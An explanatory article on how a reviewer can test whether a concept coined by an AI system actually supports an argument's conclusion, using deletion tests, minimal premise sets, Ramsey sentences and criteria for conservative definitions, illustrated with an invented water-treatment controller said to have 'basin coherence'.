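# Testing whether an unfamiliar concept does real work in an argument

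## What does it mean for a concept to do work in an argument?

An argument uses some statements, its premises, to support another statement, its conclusion. Sometimes a premise contains a concept that the argument's author coined and the reader has never learned. The reader can then ask whether the conclusion needs that concept, which is a narrower question than whether the premises are true. Logicians, philosophers of science and engineers who verify software have developed ways to find out. Most involve removing the concept, or replacing it with something simpler, and checking what remains of the argument. Philosophers long asked this question about the theoretical terms of science, such as "electron" or "force". It now also comes up when a human reviewer has to decide whether to accept a conclusion that an AI system defends in terms it coined.

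An introduced concept is one that the author coined and the reviewer has not learned. It is load-bearing if the argument fails when the reviewer removes every statement that uses it, and decorative if the conclusion follows equally well from the remaining statements. Both definitions depend on the idea of one statement following from others.

### When a conclusion follows

Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* divides arguments into deductive ones, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, and inductive ones, whose premises are meant only to give some grounds for it. A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel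 device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid because if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true too. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

If we replace the content words with letters, the toaster argument becomes "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C". Someone who had never heard of toasters could check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that a valid argument is valid whatever its non-logical words mean, provided that each word keeps one meaning throughout. This condition matters with coined words because a reader who does not know a word will have trouble noticing if its meaning shifts between lines.

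Inductive arguments are harder to assess because their form doesn't show how strong they are. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a swan called Smoothy. If all swans observed so far have been white, it is reasonable to expect that Smoothy is white, though Smoothy may well be black. How reasonable this is depends on facts about swans and on where people have looked for them. Arguments that a machine is safe often make a similar inference, from the results of trials to circumstances outside those trials.

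An argument can also depend on an unstated premise. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has the form "x is F, therefore x is not G", which is not valid in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument becomes valid when "adult unmarried male" replaces "bachelor". The inference "this is water, therefore it is H2O" also needs a further premise, but no definition of the ordinary word "water" supplies it, and people had to discover it through empirical investigation. The two inferences look so similar that a reader who knew neither "bachelor" nor "water" could not tell which one depended on that kind of discovery.

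### Concepts nobody has taught the reviewer

The base vocabulary consists of the terms a reviewer already understands, and an argument's conclusion should be stated in those terms. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar distinction for science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), he proposed that a term is theoretical with respect to a theory if that theory introduced it, and the contrasting terms are those "antecedently available and understood". These terms need not be everyday words. *Theories in Science*, Michigan Tech's course notes on the philosopher Carl Hempel, gives gravity as an example of a phenomenon that people may know only through an earlier theory. The base vocabulary therefore varies with the reviewer, and a chemist's is larger than a city councillor's when the subject is drinking water.

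AI systems can introduce concepts that no human reviewer already has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They cite the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and according to the paper, nobody has yet understood the general idea behind it.

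In one chess study, people did learn unfamiliar concepts. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts in its internal representations. The researchers kept concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that were novel when judged by a comparison of human and AlphaZero games. They then gave four of the world's top grandmasters puzzles built around these concepts, and all four improved on their baseline performance. The researchers used puzzles to avoid needing a shared language. A reviewer reading a written argument has no such puzzles and probably knows the subject less well than a grandmaster knows chess.

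In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Lean's checker is a small program that tests each chain of logic against basic axioms, and programmers have written it in several languages so that one version can catch another's bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct and "just don't know what the proof is". James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how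 much is existing technique.

Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the verifiers first checked that the theorem was exactly the right one, using a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already reviewed. The conclusion was stated in base vocabulary, so any unfamiliar concepts in the 17 million lines cannot change what Alpöge and Claude proved.

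Few arguments arrive in that condition. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding, and they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That judgment seems too strong for the Riemann proof, since a checker had confirmed every step from fixed axioms to a fixed statement. It is closer to the truth for an argument about a water plant, because a proof checker cannot verify premises about pumps and chemicals.

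### Name, definition and bridging claim

A coined word brings three things into an argument. The simplest is a name. Any other string of letters would work as well, although a name like "coherence" sounds more reassuring than "property 7". Hewitt and colleagues favour coining words for machine concepts, but they warn that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

A definition fixes how a name is used and asserts nothing further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", which by stipulation means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are therefore certain to be rational, but the definition leaves open whether any exist and whether the neighbour's dog is one. Nobody can learn something new about the moon or make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulating a definition, and logicians have developed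 this idea into formal criteria for definitions.

A missing definition alone can mislead a reader. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports experiments on how language models read documents that give words special meanings. In one case, a model answered a question about a contract wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. When a prompt stated a word's new meaning outright, GPT-6-astra followed it on 99.8 percent of 1,244 test items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0 percent. The definition is therefore the easy part of a coined word for a capable reader, since a reviewer can ask for it and apply it.

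A bridging claim links the introduced concept to something else. It is not true by definition, so it needs its own support. The idea comes from Hempel's picture of science. Hempel (1988) described the view that a theory is a pair (C, I), where C contains the basic principles, stated in the theory's own vocabulary, and I contains interpretative statements that link those principles to the phenomena the theory is meant to cover. As the Michigan Tech notes summarize it, a theory without such links would explain nothing and nobody could test it. Similarly, an argument needs a bridging claim to get from a coined word to a conclusion that doesn't use the word, unless the word's definition already contains the conclusion.

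Philosophers have doubted that definitions can be separated so neatly from claims. According to the entry on theoretical terms, no formal account of such terms allows a theory's axioms to be sorted into those true by meaning and those true by fact. Newton's laws, for example, help determine what "force" means and also describe how bodies move. Their predictions can fail even though the laws help define a word, so an author can't shield a contested principle from criticism by insisting that it merely defines the new term. A reviewer can reasonably count a statement as a definition only if it would be harmless for the author to have made it up, and treat the rest as claims.

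### One word, four arguments

In this invented example, an AI system has designed a controller for a water-treatment plant, software that adjusts the chlorine dose as conditions change. The operators want to know whether chlorine will stay within limits when something disturbs the plant. The AI system argues that the controller is safe because the controller has "basin coherence". The operators understand chlorine, limits and disturbances, but they have never heard of basin coherence. Whether the argument should persuade them depends on which of four arguments the AI system is making.

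In version A, the term means that the controller kept chlorine within limits in all 500 randomly drawn simulated disturbances. The bridging claim is that basin-coherent controllers also stay within limits under kinds of disturbance never simulated. With the definition written in, the argument runs:

Premise 1: The controller kept chlorine within limits in all 500 randomly drawn simulated disturbances.

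Premise 2: Any controller that does so also keeps chlorine within limits under kinds of disturbance that nobody has simulated.

Conclusion: The controller will keep chlorine within limits under kinds of disturbance that nobody has simulated.

This argument is valid, and anyone with the simulation log can check premise 1. The 500 runs are also evidence against a failure rate much above 0.6 percent. A controller that failed on 0.6 percent of such disturbances would get through 500 independent draws without a failure only about one time in twenty (0.994 to the power 500 is roughly 0.05). The calculation holds only for the population from which the simulator draws, so it gives no information about disturbances the simulator leaves out, such as a sensor that sends false readings.

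The argument therefore depends entirely on premise 2, which a sceptical operator doubted before anyone mentioned basin coherence. Version A is a case of relabelling, because what the argument needs from the concept, once spelled out, is an assumption already in dispute. The new word makes that assumption look like a finding. The concept is not decorative, though, since the conclusion doesn't follow without the sentences that contain it.

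Version B adds a mechanical valve that keeps chlorine within limits whatever the controller does. The conclusion now follows from the valve, and it would still follow if every sentence about basin coherence were deleted, so the concept does no work in the argument. This doesn't settle whether the controller is any good. If a second plant bought the controller without the valve, version B would give it no reason to expect its chlorine to stay within limits.

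Version C defines basin coherence by a mathematical condition that an engineer can check, and an accepted theorem links the condition to safety for disturbances up to a stated size. The argument needs the condition but not the term, because writing out the condition wherever the term appears would give a longer argument of the same strength. The concept is therefore a useful abbreviation. Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, if at tedious length, but they argue for new words partly because they are shorter. Without the word "house", for example, one would have to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. Version C's safety claim is also narrower than version A's, because it covers only disturbances up to the stated size, and one that nobody thought to simulate may be larger.

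In version D, basin coherence is a hidden property of the controller, which engineers measure indirectly. Indirect measurement is legitimate, and the entry on theoretical terms gives two examples of it. Every method of determining the force on a particle relies on some law of mechanics. Biologists call two DNA sequences homologous if they have a common ancestor sequence, and they judge whether this is likely from the number of mutations it would take to turn one sequence into the other. Hempel held that a term can be meaningful even if nobody can define it in familiar words, so version D is not suspect merely because the operators cannot define basin coherence that way.

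The operators can examine the bridging claim, which says that controllers with this property stay within limits. Engineers tested it on fresh disturbances that had not been used to devise the measurement, and it held. The verdict is new content that needs its own evidence, and this test provides some. To judge how good that evidence is, the operators can ask whether controllers with low readings did worse on the fresh disturbances. If those controllers did just as well, the measurement adds nothing. The operators can also ask whether the disturbances were of new kinds or only new draws from the old simulator. If they were only new draws, version D has the same gap as version A, despite its better equipment.

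| Version | Meaning of "basin coherence" | What the conclusion rests on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stayed within limits in all 500 simulated disturbances | The disputed step to kinds never simulated | Relabelling |
| B | As in A | The mechanical valve | Decorative |
| C | A checkable mathematical condition | The condition and an accepted theorem, up to a stated size | Useful abbreviation of needed content |
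| D | A hidden property, measured indirectly | A bridging claim checked on fresh disturbances | New content needing its own evidence |

### Replacing the concept, and the limit of doing so

A reviewer who does not know which version they are reading can find out by removing or replacing the concept. Deleting every sentence that contains it shows whether the rest of the argument supports the conclusion alone. Replacing it with a weaker notion, such as staying within limits in most of the 500 runs, shows how much of the concept's strength the conclusion needs. Replacing it with a familiar proxy, such as "passed its simulation tests", shows whether the new concept adds anything to what the reviewer already had.

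These replacements can show that an argument needs a concept, but not that the claims containing it are true. The toaster argument needs "made of gold", since nothing else connects toasters with time travel, yet both sentences that contain the phrase are false. Similarly, the operators could establish that version C needs its mathematical condition and still be in danger if the engineer who checked the condition made a mistake. A bad verdict doesn't refute the conclusion either, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The controller in version A may be perfectly safe.

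## What happens when the concept is deleted or replaced by a blank?

The deletion test asks whether a conclusion still follows once every sentence about the introduced concept has gone. A reviewer can run it with a pencil:

1. Split compound sentences so that each makes one claim.
2. Mark every sentence that contains the concept, including those that refer to it by a pronoun, an abbreviation or another coined term.
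3. Cross out the marked sentences.
4. Read what is left and ask whether the conclusion follows from it.

Splitting matters because authors often put two claims into one sentence. Suppose the AI system wrote that the controller has basin coherence and that a mechanical valve caps the chlorine. Deleting the whole sentence would also remove the claim about the valve, so the concept would seem necessary even if the argument needed only the valve.

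Version A of the water-plant argument has three sentences, which define basin coherence in terms of the 500 simulated runs, state that this controller has it, and make the bridging claim. All three contain the concept, so deleting them leaves nothing. In fairness to the AI system, the reviewer can put back the log of the 500 runs, which exists whether or not anyone coins a word for it. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the log covers only simulated disturbances. The concept therefore does real work in the argument, and the part the argument needs is the bridging claim.

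In version B, the sentence about the valve survives and yields the conclusion alone, so the concept is decorative.

Both verdicts concern whether the conclusion logically follows without the deleted sentences. Researchers use experiments to study the separate, causal question of whether removing a step from an AI model's reasoning would have changed its answer.

### When two reasons each suffice

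In version B, the reviewer could instead delete the valve first and keep the sentences about basin coherence. The conclusion would still follow, however doubtful the bridging claim is, so the valve would look as dispensable as the concept did. A reviewer who tested the two reasons separately, found each unnecessary and deleted both would have no argument left.

This does little harm in version B, where one of the reasons rests on a disputed assumption and the reviewer would keep the valve anyway. It can do more harm when both reasons are good. Suppose the plant has both the valve and the controller from version C, whose mathematical condition guarantees safety for disturbances up to a stated size. Up to that size, either the valve or the condition is enough to guarantee safety. By the deletion test, the condition is decorative, which is correct as long as the valve works. If the operators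 then let the condition lapse at the next software update, they lose a good second defence without noticing.

### Finding every minimal set of premises

The remedy is to list every minimal set of premises. A set is minimal if the conclusion follows from the whole set but not from any smaller part of it. In version B, the claim about the valve is one minimal set. The claim that the controller is basin-coherent and the bridging claim together form another. The reviewer can then see that the argument contains two reasons for its conclusion and that only one uses the concept.

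Computer scientists have automated this search in ontologies, which are formal lists of statements about a subject, such as "every pneumonia is a lung disease". Many contain tens of thousands of statements. When an ontology implies something absurd, somebody has to find the few statements responsible. *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020) surveys this task across several fields. Ontology researchers call a minimal set of statements that produces the consequence a "justification", although its members may well be false.

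The simplest method finds a single justification. A program checks each statement in turn and permanently drops it if the consequence still follows without it. One pass is enough, but the result depends on the order. On version B, the program drops both basin-coherence claims and keeps the valve if it tests those claims first, but it keeps the claims and drops the valve if it tests the valve first. An author could therefore make a coined concept look indispensable by choosing which statements to test first, even though every step is valid.

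Peñaloza gives a small example with several justifications. Five points, u to y, have eight one-way links between them: u→v, u→w, v→w, v→x, v→y, x→w, x→y and y→u. The links play the part of premises, and the conclusion is that one can get from u to w. There are three routes:

- directly, by u→w
- through v, by u→v and v→w
- through v and x, by u→v, v→x and x→w

Only the links v→y, x→y and y→u are idle, because they are on none of the three routes from u to w. But all eight links look idle when deleted one at a time, because no link is on all three routes, so at least one route always remains.

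To find all the justifications, programs often add the denial of the conclusion to the premises. If the conclusion follows, the resulting set is contradictory. The program then looks for minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are contradictory but would become consistent if any one member were dropped. In version B, the denial contradicts the valve claim, and also the two basin-coherence claims taken together. Removing the denial from each subset leaves the two justifications. If a contradictory subset doesn't include the denial, the premises contradict one another, which is a worse problem for the argument. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) describes one such program, MARCO, which repeatedly picks the largest set it has not yet explored and checks whether its members can all be true. If they can't, the program trims the set until it is minimal.

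Other programs look for correction sets, which are minimal groups of statements whose removal ends the contradiction. *Towards Efficient Axiom Pinpointing of EL+ Ontologies* (2015) explains that a correction set contains at least one member of every minimal unsatisfiable subset and no unnecessary members, so a program that has all the correction sets can compute the subsets from them. A human critic can also use correction sets to find which claims to refute. If we hold the denial fixed, a correction set for version B consists of the valve claim and one of the basin-coherence claims. If a critic refuted only the bridging claim, the conclusion would still follow from the remaining claims.

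The full search can take a long time. An argument with ten steps in a row and two independent ways of making each step has 1,024 minimal sets, and Peñaloza notes that no method can list exponentially many sets in less than exponential time. Even so, by 2020 one of the programs, PULi, had found all the justifications for each of 5,415,670 simple consequences of SNOMED, a very large medical ontology.

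Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Union and Intersection of all Justifications*, give some evidence of how often deleting one statement at a time misleads. They prove that deleting each statement in turn, and restoring it before trying the next, finds exactly the statements that all the justifications share. Of the more than 100,000 consequences they examined from 95 real ontologies, more than 85 percent had only one justification, so the test found every statement that mattered. For 2.35 percent, the justifications shared no statements, so every statement looked unnecessary. That proportion rose to 16 percent among consequences with several justifications. The test probably misleads more often for arguments, because people who build ontologies have little reason to support the same consequence twice, while an author who wants to persuade will often give several reasons for the same conclusion.

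A person can do the search by hand when the argument is short. Five premises have 32 subsets, but most need no checking, because if the conclusion follows from one set, it also follows from every larger set that contains it, and if it doesn't follow from a set, it doesn't follow from any of its subsets.

These shortcuts assume that adding a premise never undermines a conclusion, which is true only of deductive arguments. For example, we have less reason to expect Smoothy the swan to be white once we learn that Smoothy comes from a lake where the swans are black. Deletion can therefore make an inductive argument look stronger than it was. If the AI system had written that basin coherence is unreliable in hot weather, the reviewer would delete that warning too. The reviewer needs to list any deleted warnings separately.

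### Replacing the name with a blank

Deleting the sentences about basin coherence shows that version A depends on something in them. To find out what, the reviewer can use the placeholder test, which keeps the sentences but replaces the name with X throughout. The reviewer then accepts only inferences that rest on something stated about X in the argument.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, describes a detective who uses letters in place of the culprits' names. In the drawing room of a country house, the detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what the detective says, but they can still follow the story. If they later learn that it is true of Plum,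 Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, they will know who X, Y and Z are. A reviewer who meets a coined term such as "basin coherence" is in much the same position, except that the term has associations that "X" lacks.

Replacing a term with a blank removes the associations its words carry from ordinary use. Suppose an AI system writes, "The controller has basin coherence, so its responses hang together and it will recover from a disturbance." Many readers would accept this because coherent things do hang together in the ordinary sense of the word. With the blank, the sentence becomes, "The controller has X, so its responses hang together and it will recover from a disturbance." Nothing supports this inference unless the argument has stated elsewhere that things with X recover from disturbances. The AI system may be able to supply the missing statement, which the reviewer can then examine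 like any other bridging claim.

### A separate symbol for each occurrence

If the reviewer replaces every occurrence of the name with the same X, they assume that the name means the same thing each time, which may be what is in doubt. In a stricter version of the test, the reviewer gives each occurrence its own symbol (X1, X2 and so on) and treats two symbols as the same only where the argument contains a reason to.

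Applied to version A, this explains why the argument may sound better than it is. The simulations support the statement that the controller is basin-coherent if this means staying within limits in the 500 runs. Call that X1. The bridging claim, that basin-coherent controllers are safe, is easy to believe only if the term means something stronger, such as returning to limits after any disturbance whatever. Call that X2. The argument now reads:

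Premise 1: The controller is X1.

Premise 2: Everything that is X2 is safe.

Conclusion: The controller is safe.

This argument is invalid without the further premise that everything X1 is also X2, meaning that any controller that passes 500 simulated runs will return to limits after any disturbance. The sceptical operator never accepted that premise. If the AI system replies that it meant X1 throughout, the argument becomes valid again, but premise 2 becomes the claim that every controller that passes the 500 runs is safe. That claim lacks the plausibility premise 2 had when the word meant X2.

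Familiar words sometimes need the same treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "red", which describes visible objects but which Newton also applied, in his theory of light, to particles too small to see. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have needed two predicates, "red1" for the objects and "red2" for the particles, to keep observational and theoretical vocabulary strictly separate. In the controller argument, "safe" should have a subscript if the AI system uses it for simulated runs in one paragraph and for the real plant in the next.

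The stricter test adds little work for an author who defines the concept once and keeps to the definition, because all the symbols are then interchangeable and the reviewer can merge them at once. A long argument with no definition will need many premises to link the symbols, and the number of these premises is a fair measure of how much the reader has had to assume.

### The Ramsey sentence

Lewis points out that the detective could have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and then told the same story, and the listeners would have learned almost the same things. That version is the story's Ramsey sentence, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed the device in *Theories* (1929). To form one, the reviewer joins all the premises into a single sentence, replaces the coined term with a variable throughout, and writes "there is some property X such that" in front.

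An argument keeps all its conclusions in base vocabulary when the reviewer replaces the concept with a blank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same observational consequences. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis states the result for base vocabulary of any kind. It holds because a derivation of such a conclusion can use only what the premises state about the concept, so it would work equally well for any other property that fitted the same statements. The derivation therefore needs only the premise that some property fits them. For deductive arguments, this formally justifies the placeholder test.

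The Ramsey sentence can also show that a concept adds nothing. Let "safe" be short for "keeps chlorine within limits under kinds of disturbance that nobody has simulated", and suppose the AI system offers no definition of basin coherence. Its premises are that the controller has the property and that everything with the property is safe. The Ramsey sentence is:

There is some property X such that the controller is X and everything X is safe.

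In symbols, with c for the controller and S for "safe", this is ∃X (X(c) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → S(y))). It is provably equivalent to S(c), "the controller is safe".

Suppose some property X fits the description. The controller has X, and everything with X is safe, so the controller is safe.

Now suppose only that the controller is safe, and let X be the property of being safe. The controller has X, and everything that has X is safe, so some property fits the description.

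With the name blanked out, the premises amount to no more than the conclusion. An operator who doubts that the controller is safe has the same reason to doubt that any such X exists. The argument is valid but gives the operator no reason to believe the controller is safe, a fault that resembles begging the question.

Adding version A's definition changes the result. The Ramsey sentence now includes the clause that a controller has X if and only if it kept chlorine within limits in all 500 runs. Only one class of controllers satisfies that clause, so we can write "passed" in place of X:

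The controller passed, and everything that passes is safe.

The second clause restates the disputed assumption in words the operators already use. Logicians studying interpolation have asked when such statements can be found in shared vocabulary.

In version D, engineers measure basin coherence indirectly. Replacing "basin coherence" with a blank gives the Ramsey sentence "there is some property X such that the controller has a high reading, everything with a high reading has X, and everything with X is safe". This is equivalent to "the controller has a high reading, and everything with a high reading is safe". If such an X exists, everything with a high reading is safe. Conversely, if everything with a high reading is safe, X can be the property of having a high reading. We can therefore remove the hidden property, leaving a claim that engineers can test by taking readings and then disturbing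 the controllers.

Lewis asks more of a theory than Ramsey did. He holds in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that an author who introduces a name implies that exactly one thing fits the description, and that the term names nothing if several things fit. The undefined version of the controller argument fails this requirement. If the controller is safe, being safe and being this particular controller both fit the description, so on Lewis's account "basin coherence" would name nothing, however good the controller was. Scientists may be able to meet this standard for a mature theory, but it seems harsh for a newly coined concept. A reviewer could still use it to ask what else the AI system can state about X that would rule out some of the properties that fit.

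### Measuring what one sentence adds

Ramsey also used the device to give the meaning of a single theoretical statement. One forms the Ramsey sentence of everything else one accepts, which he calls the stock, and then forms a second with the statement added to the stock. The statement's meaning is the difference between the two Ramsey sentences, expressed in terms available without the theory.

Ramsey's example in *Theories* is a person who moves among three places and reports only seeing blue, seeing red, feeling their eyes open or shut, and stepping forward or back. In the theory that explains these reports, the first place is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes according to no known law. Suppose someone adds that the third place is blue at noon. If we already accept that the person is elsewhere at noon, or has their eyes shut, this statement makes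 no difference to anything they could report, so it has no meaning in Ramsey's sense. If we accept neither, it rules out their seeing red at the third place at noon. The meaning of a theoretical statement therefore depends on what else we accept, and a statement without meaning now may acquire one later, for example if someone discovers the law that governs the third place.

The same comparison works for the controller. Without a definition, "the controller has basin coherence" adds only that the controller has some property, which is true of everything. Adding the bridging claim changes the Ramsey sentence to "the controller is safe", so the bridging claim adds only the conclusion itself.

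Ramsey warns against splitting up a theory's sentences. He compares them to sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time". We can reason about the characters as long as we take all the sentences to be about the same story. All the statements about X must therefore fall under a single "there is some property X". If each premise has its own, the controller argument becomes "there is some property that the controller has, and there is some property such that everything with it is safe". Both halves are true even of a dangerous controller, since it has the property of being a controller, and everything with the property of being safe is safe. Giving each premise its own "there is some property" is the formal counterpart of the shift from X1 to X2.

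### Newman's objection

A year before Ramsey wrote, the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for claims of the form "there is some relation such that...". *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) responds to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related, and never their qualities. Newman explains structure with a map of acquaintances. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted, then four dots joined in a ring have the same structure as the four people.

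Given any four objects, such as four spoons, we can list four pairs that form a ring and define a relation that holds only between those pairs. So it is always true that some relation arranges four spoons in a ring, and we learn from this only that there are enough spoons. Newman concluded that if all we know about the external world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, we know nothing about it beyond the number of things it contains.

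Newman also answered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation. Once the objects have names, we can find relations that are more than lists and still fit the required pattern. If the four objects are called a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. This relation is trivial, but ruling out trivial relations requires a standard of importance, and Newman saw no way to apply one to relations about which nothing else is known. He avoided the problem by admitting that we understand at least one definite relation directly.

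Ramsey sentences also begin with "there is some", so philosophers have raised the same objection to them. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in a 1985 paper, quoted in Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, that Ramsey's procedure threatens to turn physics into mere mathematical truths. They held that if a theory is consistent and its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows automatically, given the right number of objects. Ketland found this very nearly right and proved a more exact version, that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that agrees with the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable objects.

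Agreement with the observable facts is a substantial demand. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists, among common confusions about Newman, the claim that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. Benétreau-Dupin (2011) explains in *An Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* that this happens only if we replace every term with a variable. Ramsey kept the observational terms. In the controller argument, if we replace "safe" as well as "basin coherence", we get "there are properties X and S such that the controller is X and everything X is S". This is true of every controller, since X and S can both be the property of being a controller. If we put "safe" back, the sentence again amounts to "the controller is safe", which may be false. The variable has to be tied to terms the reviewer already understands, and these terms supply all the content that the reviewer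 can check.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a Ramsey sentence captures enough of what a theory states about unobservable things. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, defends the Ramsey sentence and argues that the charge of triviality comes from neglecting the role of observation. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that the Ramsey sentence would be a poor account of a theory's structural content even if we restricted which properties the variables could stand for. A reviewer can leave this dispute open when the argument is deductive and its conclusion is about chlorine, because the Ramsey sentence preserves every such conclusion.

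Inductive arguments are more vulnerable to Newman's point. Suppose the AI system argues that this controller will probably stay within limits because it has basin coherence, as did 40 earlier controllers that all stayed within limits. With the name blanked out, the premise is only that the 40 successful controllers and this one share some property. That is true however bad this one is, because "being one of those 40 or this one" is such a property. Blanking out the name can therefore ruin a good argument. If the original argument was good, this was partly because engineers could tell which controllers had basin coherence before they knew how each had performed. The reviewer should therefore ask the AI system to state in base vocabulary how engineers recognise the property, and should keep that statement when replacing the name with X.

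## If a concept can be defined away, was it needed?

In version C of the water-plant argument, a reviewer can replace "basin coherence" with the mathematical condition wherever the term appears. Whether this is safe depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two criteria for definitions. Let L be the base vocabulary plus whatever the reviewer already accepts in it, and let L+ be L plus a new term and its definition.

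A definition is conservative if every formula of L that is provable in L+ is already provable in L. It makes its term eliminable if every formula of L+ is provably equivalent, in L+, to some formula of L, so that every sentence containing the term can be translated into one without it.

The encyclopedia compares two definitions from arithmetic:

- Gx if and only if x > 3 and x < 10
- Gx if and only if x > y and x < 10

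The first definition meets both criteria. For example, "exactly six whole numbers are G" translates into "exactly six whole numbers lie between 3 and 10". The second definition has a letter, y, on the right that doesn't appear on the left, which a reviewer can spot without knowing what G is for. The definition therefore has to hold whatever y is. Let x be 5. If y is 3, the right side is true, so 5 is G. If y is 7, the right side is false, so 5 is not G. From this contradiction anyone can prove any statement of arithmetic, true or false, so the definition is not conservative.

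Definitions in what the encyclopedia calls normal form always meet both criteria. To define a predicate this way, the author writes "x is G if and only if" followed by a formula that doesn't contain G or any letter missing from the left side. To define a name, the author must also prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Suppose the AI system writes, "Let d be the dose at which chlorine settles after a disturbance." If the level never settles, or settles at different doses on different days, the AI system has made a false assumption about the plant by introducing the name.

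### Unfolding a definition

Unfolding a definition means replacing the term with its definition throughout a proof. Suppose the condition in version C, M, is that every adjustment at least halves the gap between the chlorine level and its target. Let B stand for "is basin-coherent", S for "keeps chlorine within limits after disturbances up to the stated size", and c for the controller. The AI system's proof runs:

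1. For every x, B(x) if and only if M(x). (definition)
2. M(c). (the engineer's check)
3. B(c). (from 1 and 2)
4. For every x, if B(x) then S(x). (the accepted theorem)
5. S(c). (from 3 and 4)

Now write M in place of B. Line 1 becomes "M(x) if and only if M(x)", which is true of anything, so we can drop it. Line 3 becomes a copy of line 2, so we can drop that too. Three lines remain:

1. M(c).
2. For every x, if M(x) then S(x).
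3. S(c).

The new proof doesn't use the concept, but it needs the same check and theorem as the old one. Unfolding also shows the reviewer what to look up, namely whether the accepted theorem is about M itself. If the textbook proves safety only for controllers that meet some stronger condition, the AI system has used one name for two things, and line 2 of the unfolded proof is unsupported.

### Definitions that prove something new

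If a supposed definition lets its author prove a new result in base vocabulary, it was carrying an assumption. This can be hard to see when the definition comes in pieces. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, discusses partial definitions, each of which fixes how to apply a term under one test condition. The AI system could introduce basin coherence with two of them:

- A controller that has been through the simulator is basin-coherent if and only if it stayed within limits there.
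- A controller that has met a kind of disturbance nobody simulated is basin-coherent if and only if it stayed within limits then.

Either rule alone is harmless, since it only explains how to use the word in one situation. Together they imply that any controller that passed in the simulator will stay within limits when it later meets a kind of disturbance that was not simulated, which is what the sceptical operator doubted. Hempel concluded that a set of such rules usually both assigns a meaning and makes an empirical claim. A reviewer should therefore test all the definitions of a term together.

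A more famous and disputed case is Hume's Principle, which states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one. Neo-Fregeans, who want to derive arithmetic from logic and definitions, regard it as a definition of "the number of". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it meets neither criterion. Adding it to second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as things, makes it possible to prove for every n that at least n objects exist. Some neo-Fregeans answer that such principles need to satisfy only a restricted form of conservativeness. The logician George Boolos showed one danger of relaxing the criterion when he found a principle of the same kind that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. Conservative definitions of different terms can't contradict each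 other in this way, so a reviewer only has to check each one separately.

### Whether a definition exists

An AI system may use a concept without defining it, leaving a reviewer to work out whether the rest of the argument defines it. The mathematician Alessandro Padoa showed that it doesn't if there are two interpretations that make all the premises true and agree on everything in the base vocabulary, but in which the concept applies to different things.

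In version D, everything with a high reading has the hidden property, and everything with the property is safe. The property could belong to only the controllers with high readings, or to all the safe controllers. If some safe controller has a low reading, these two interpretations differ on whether it has the property, although they match on every reading and safety record. The premises therefore don't define the property. The Ramsey sentence still doesn't name it, so a concept may be dispensable even if it can't be defined.

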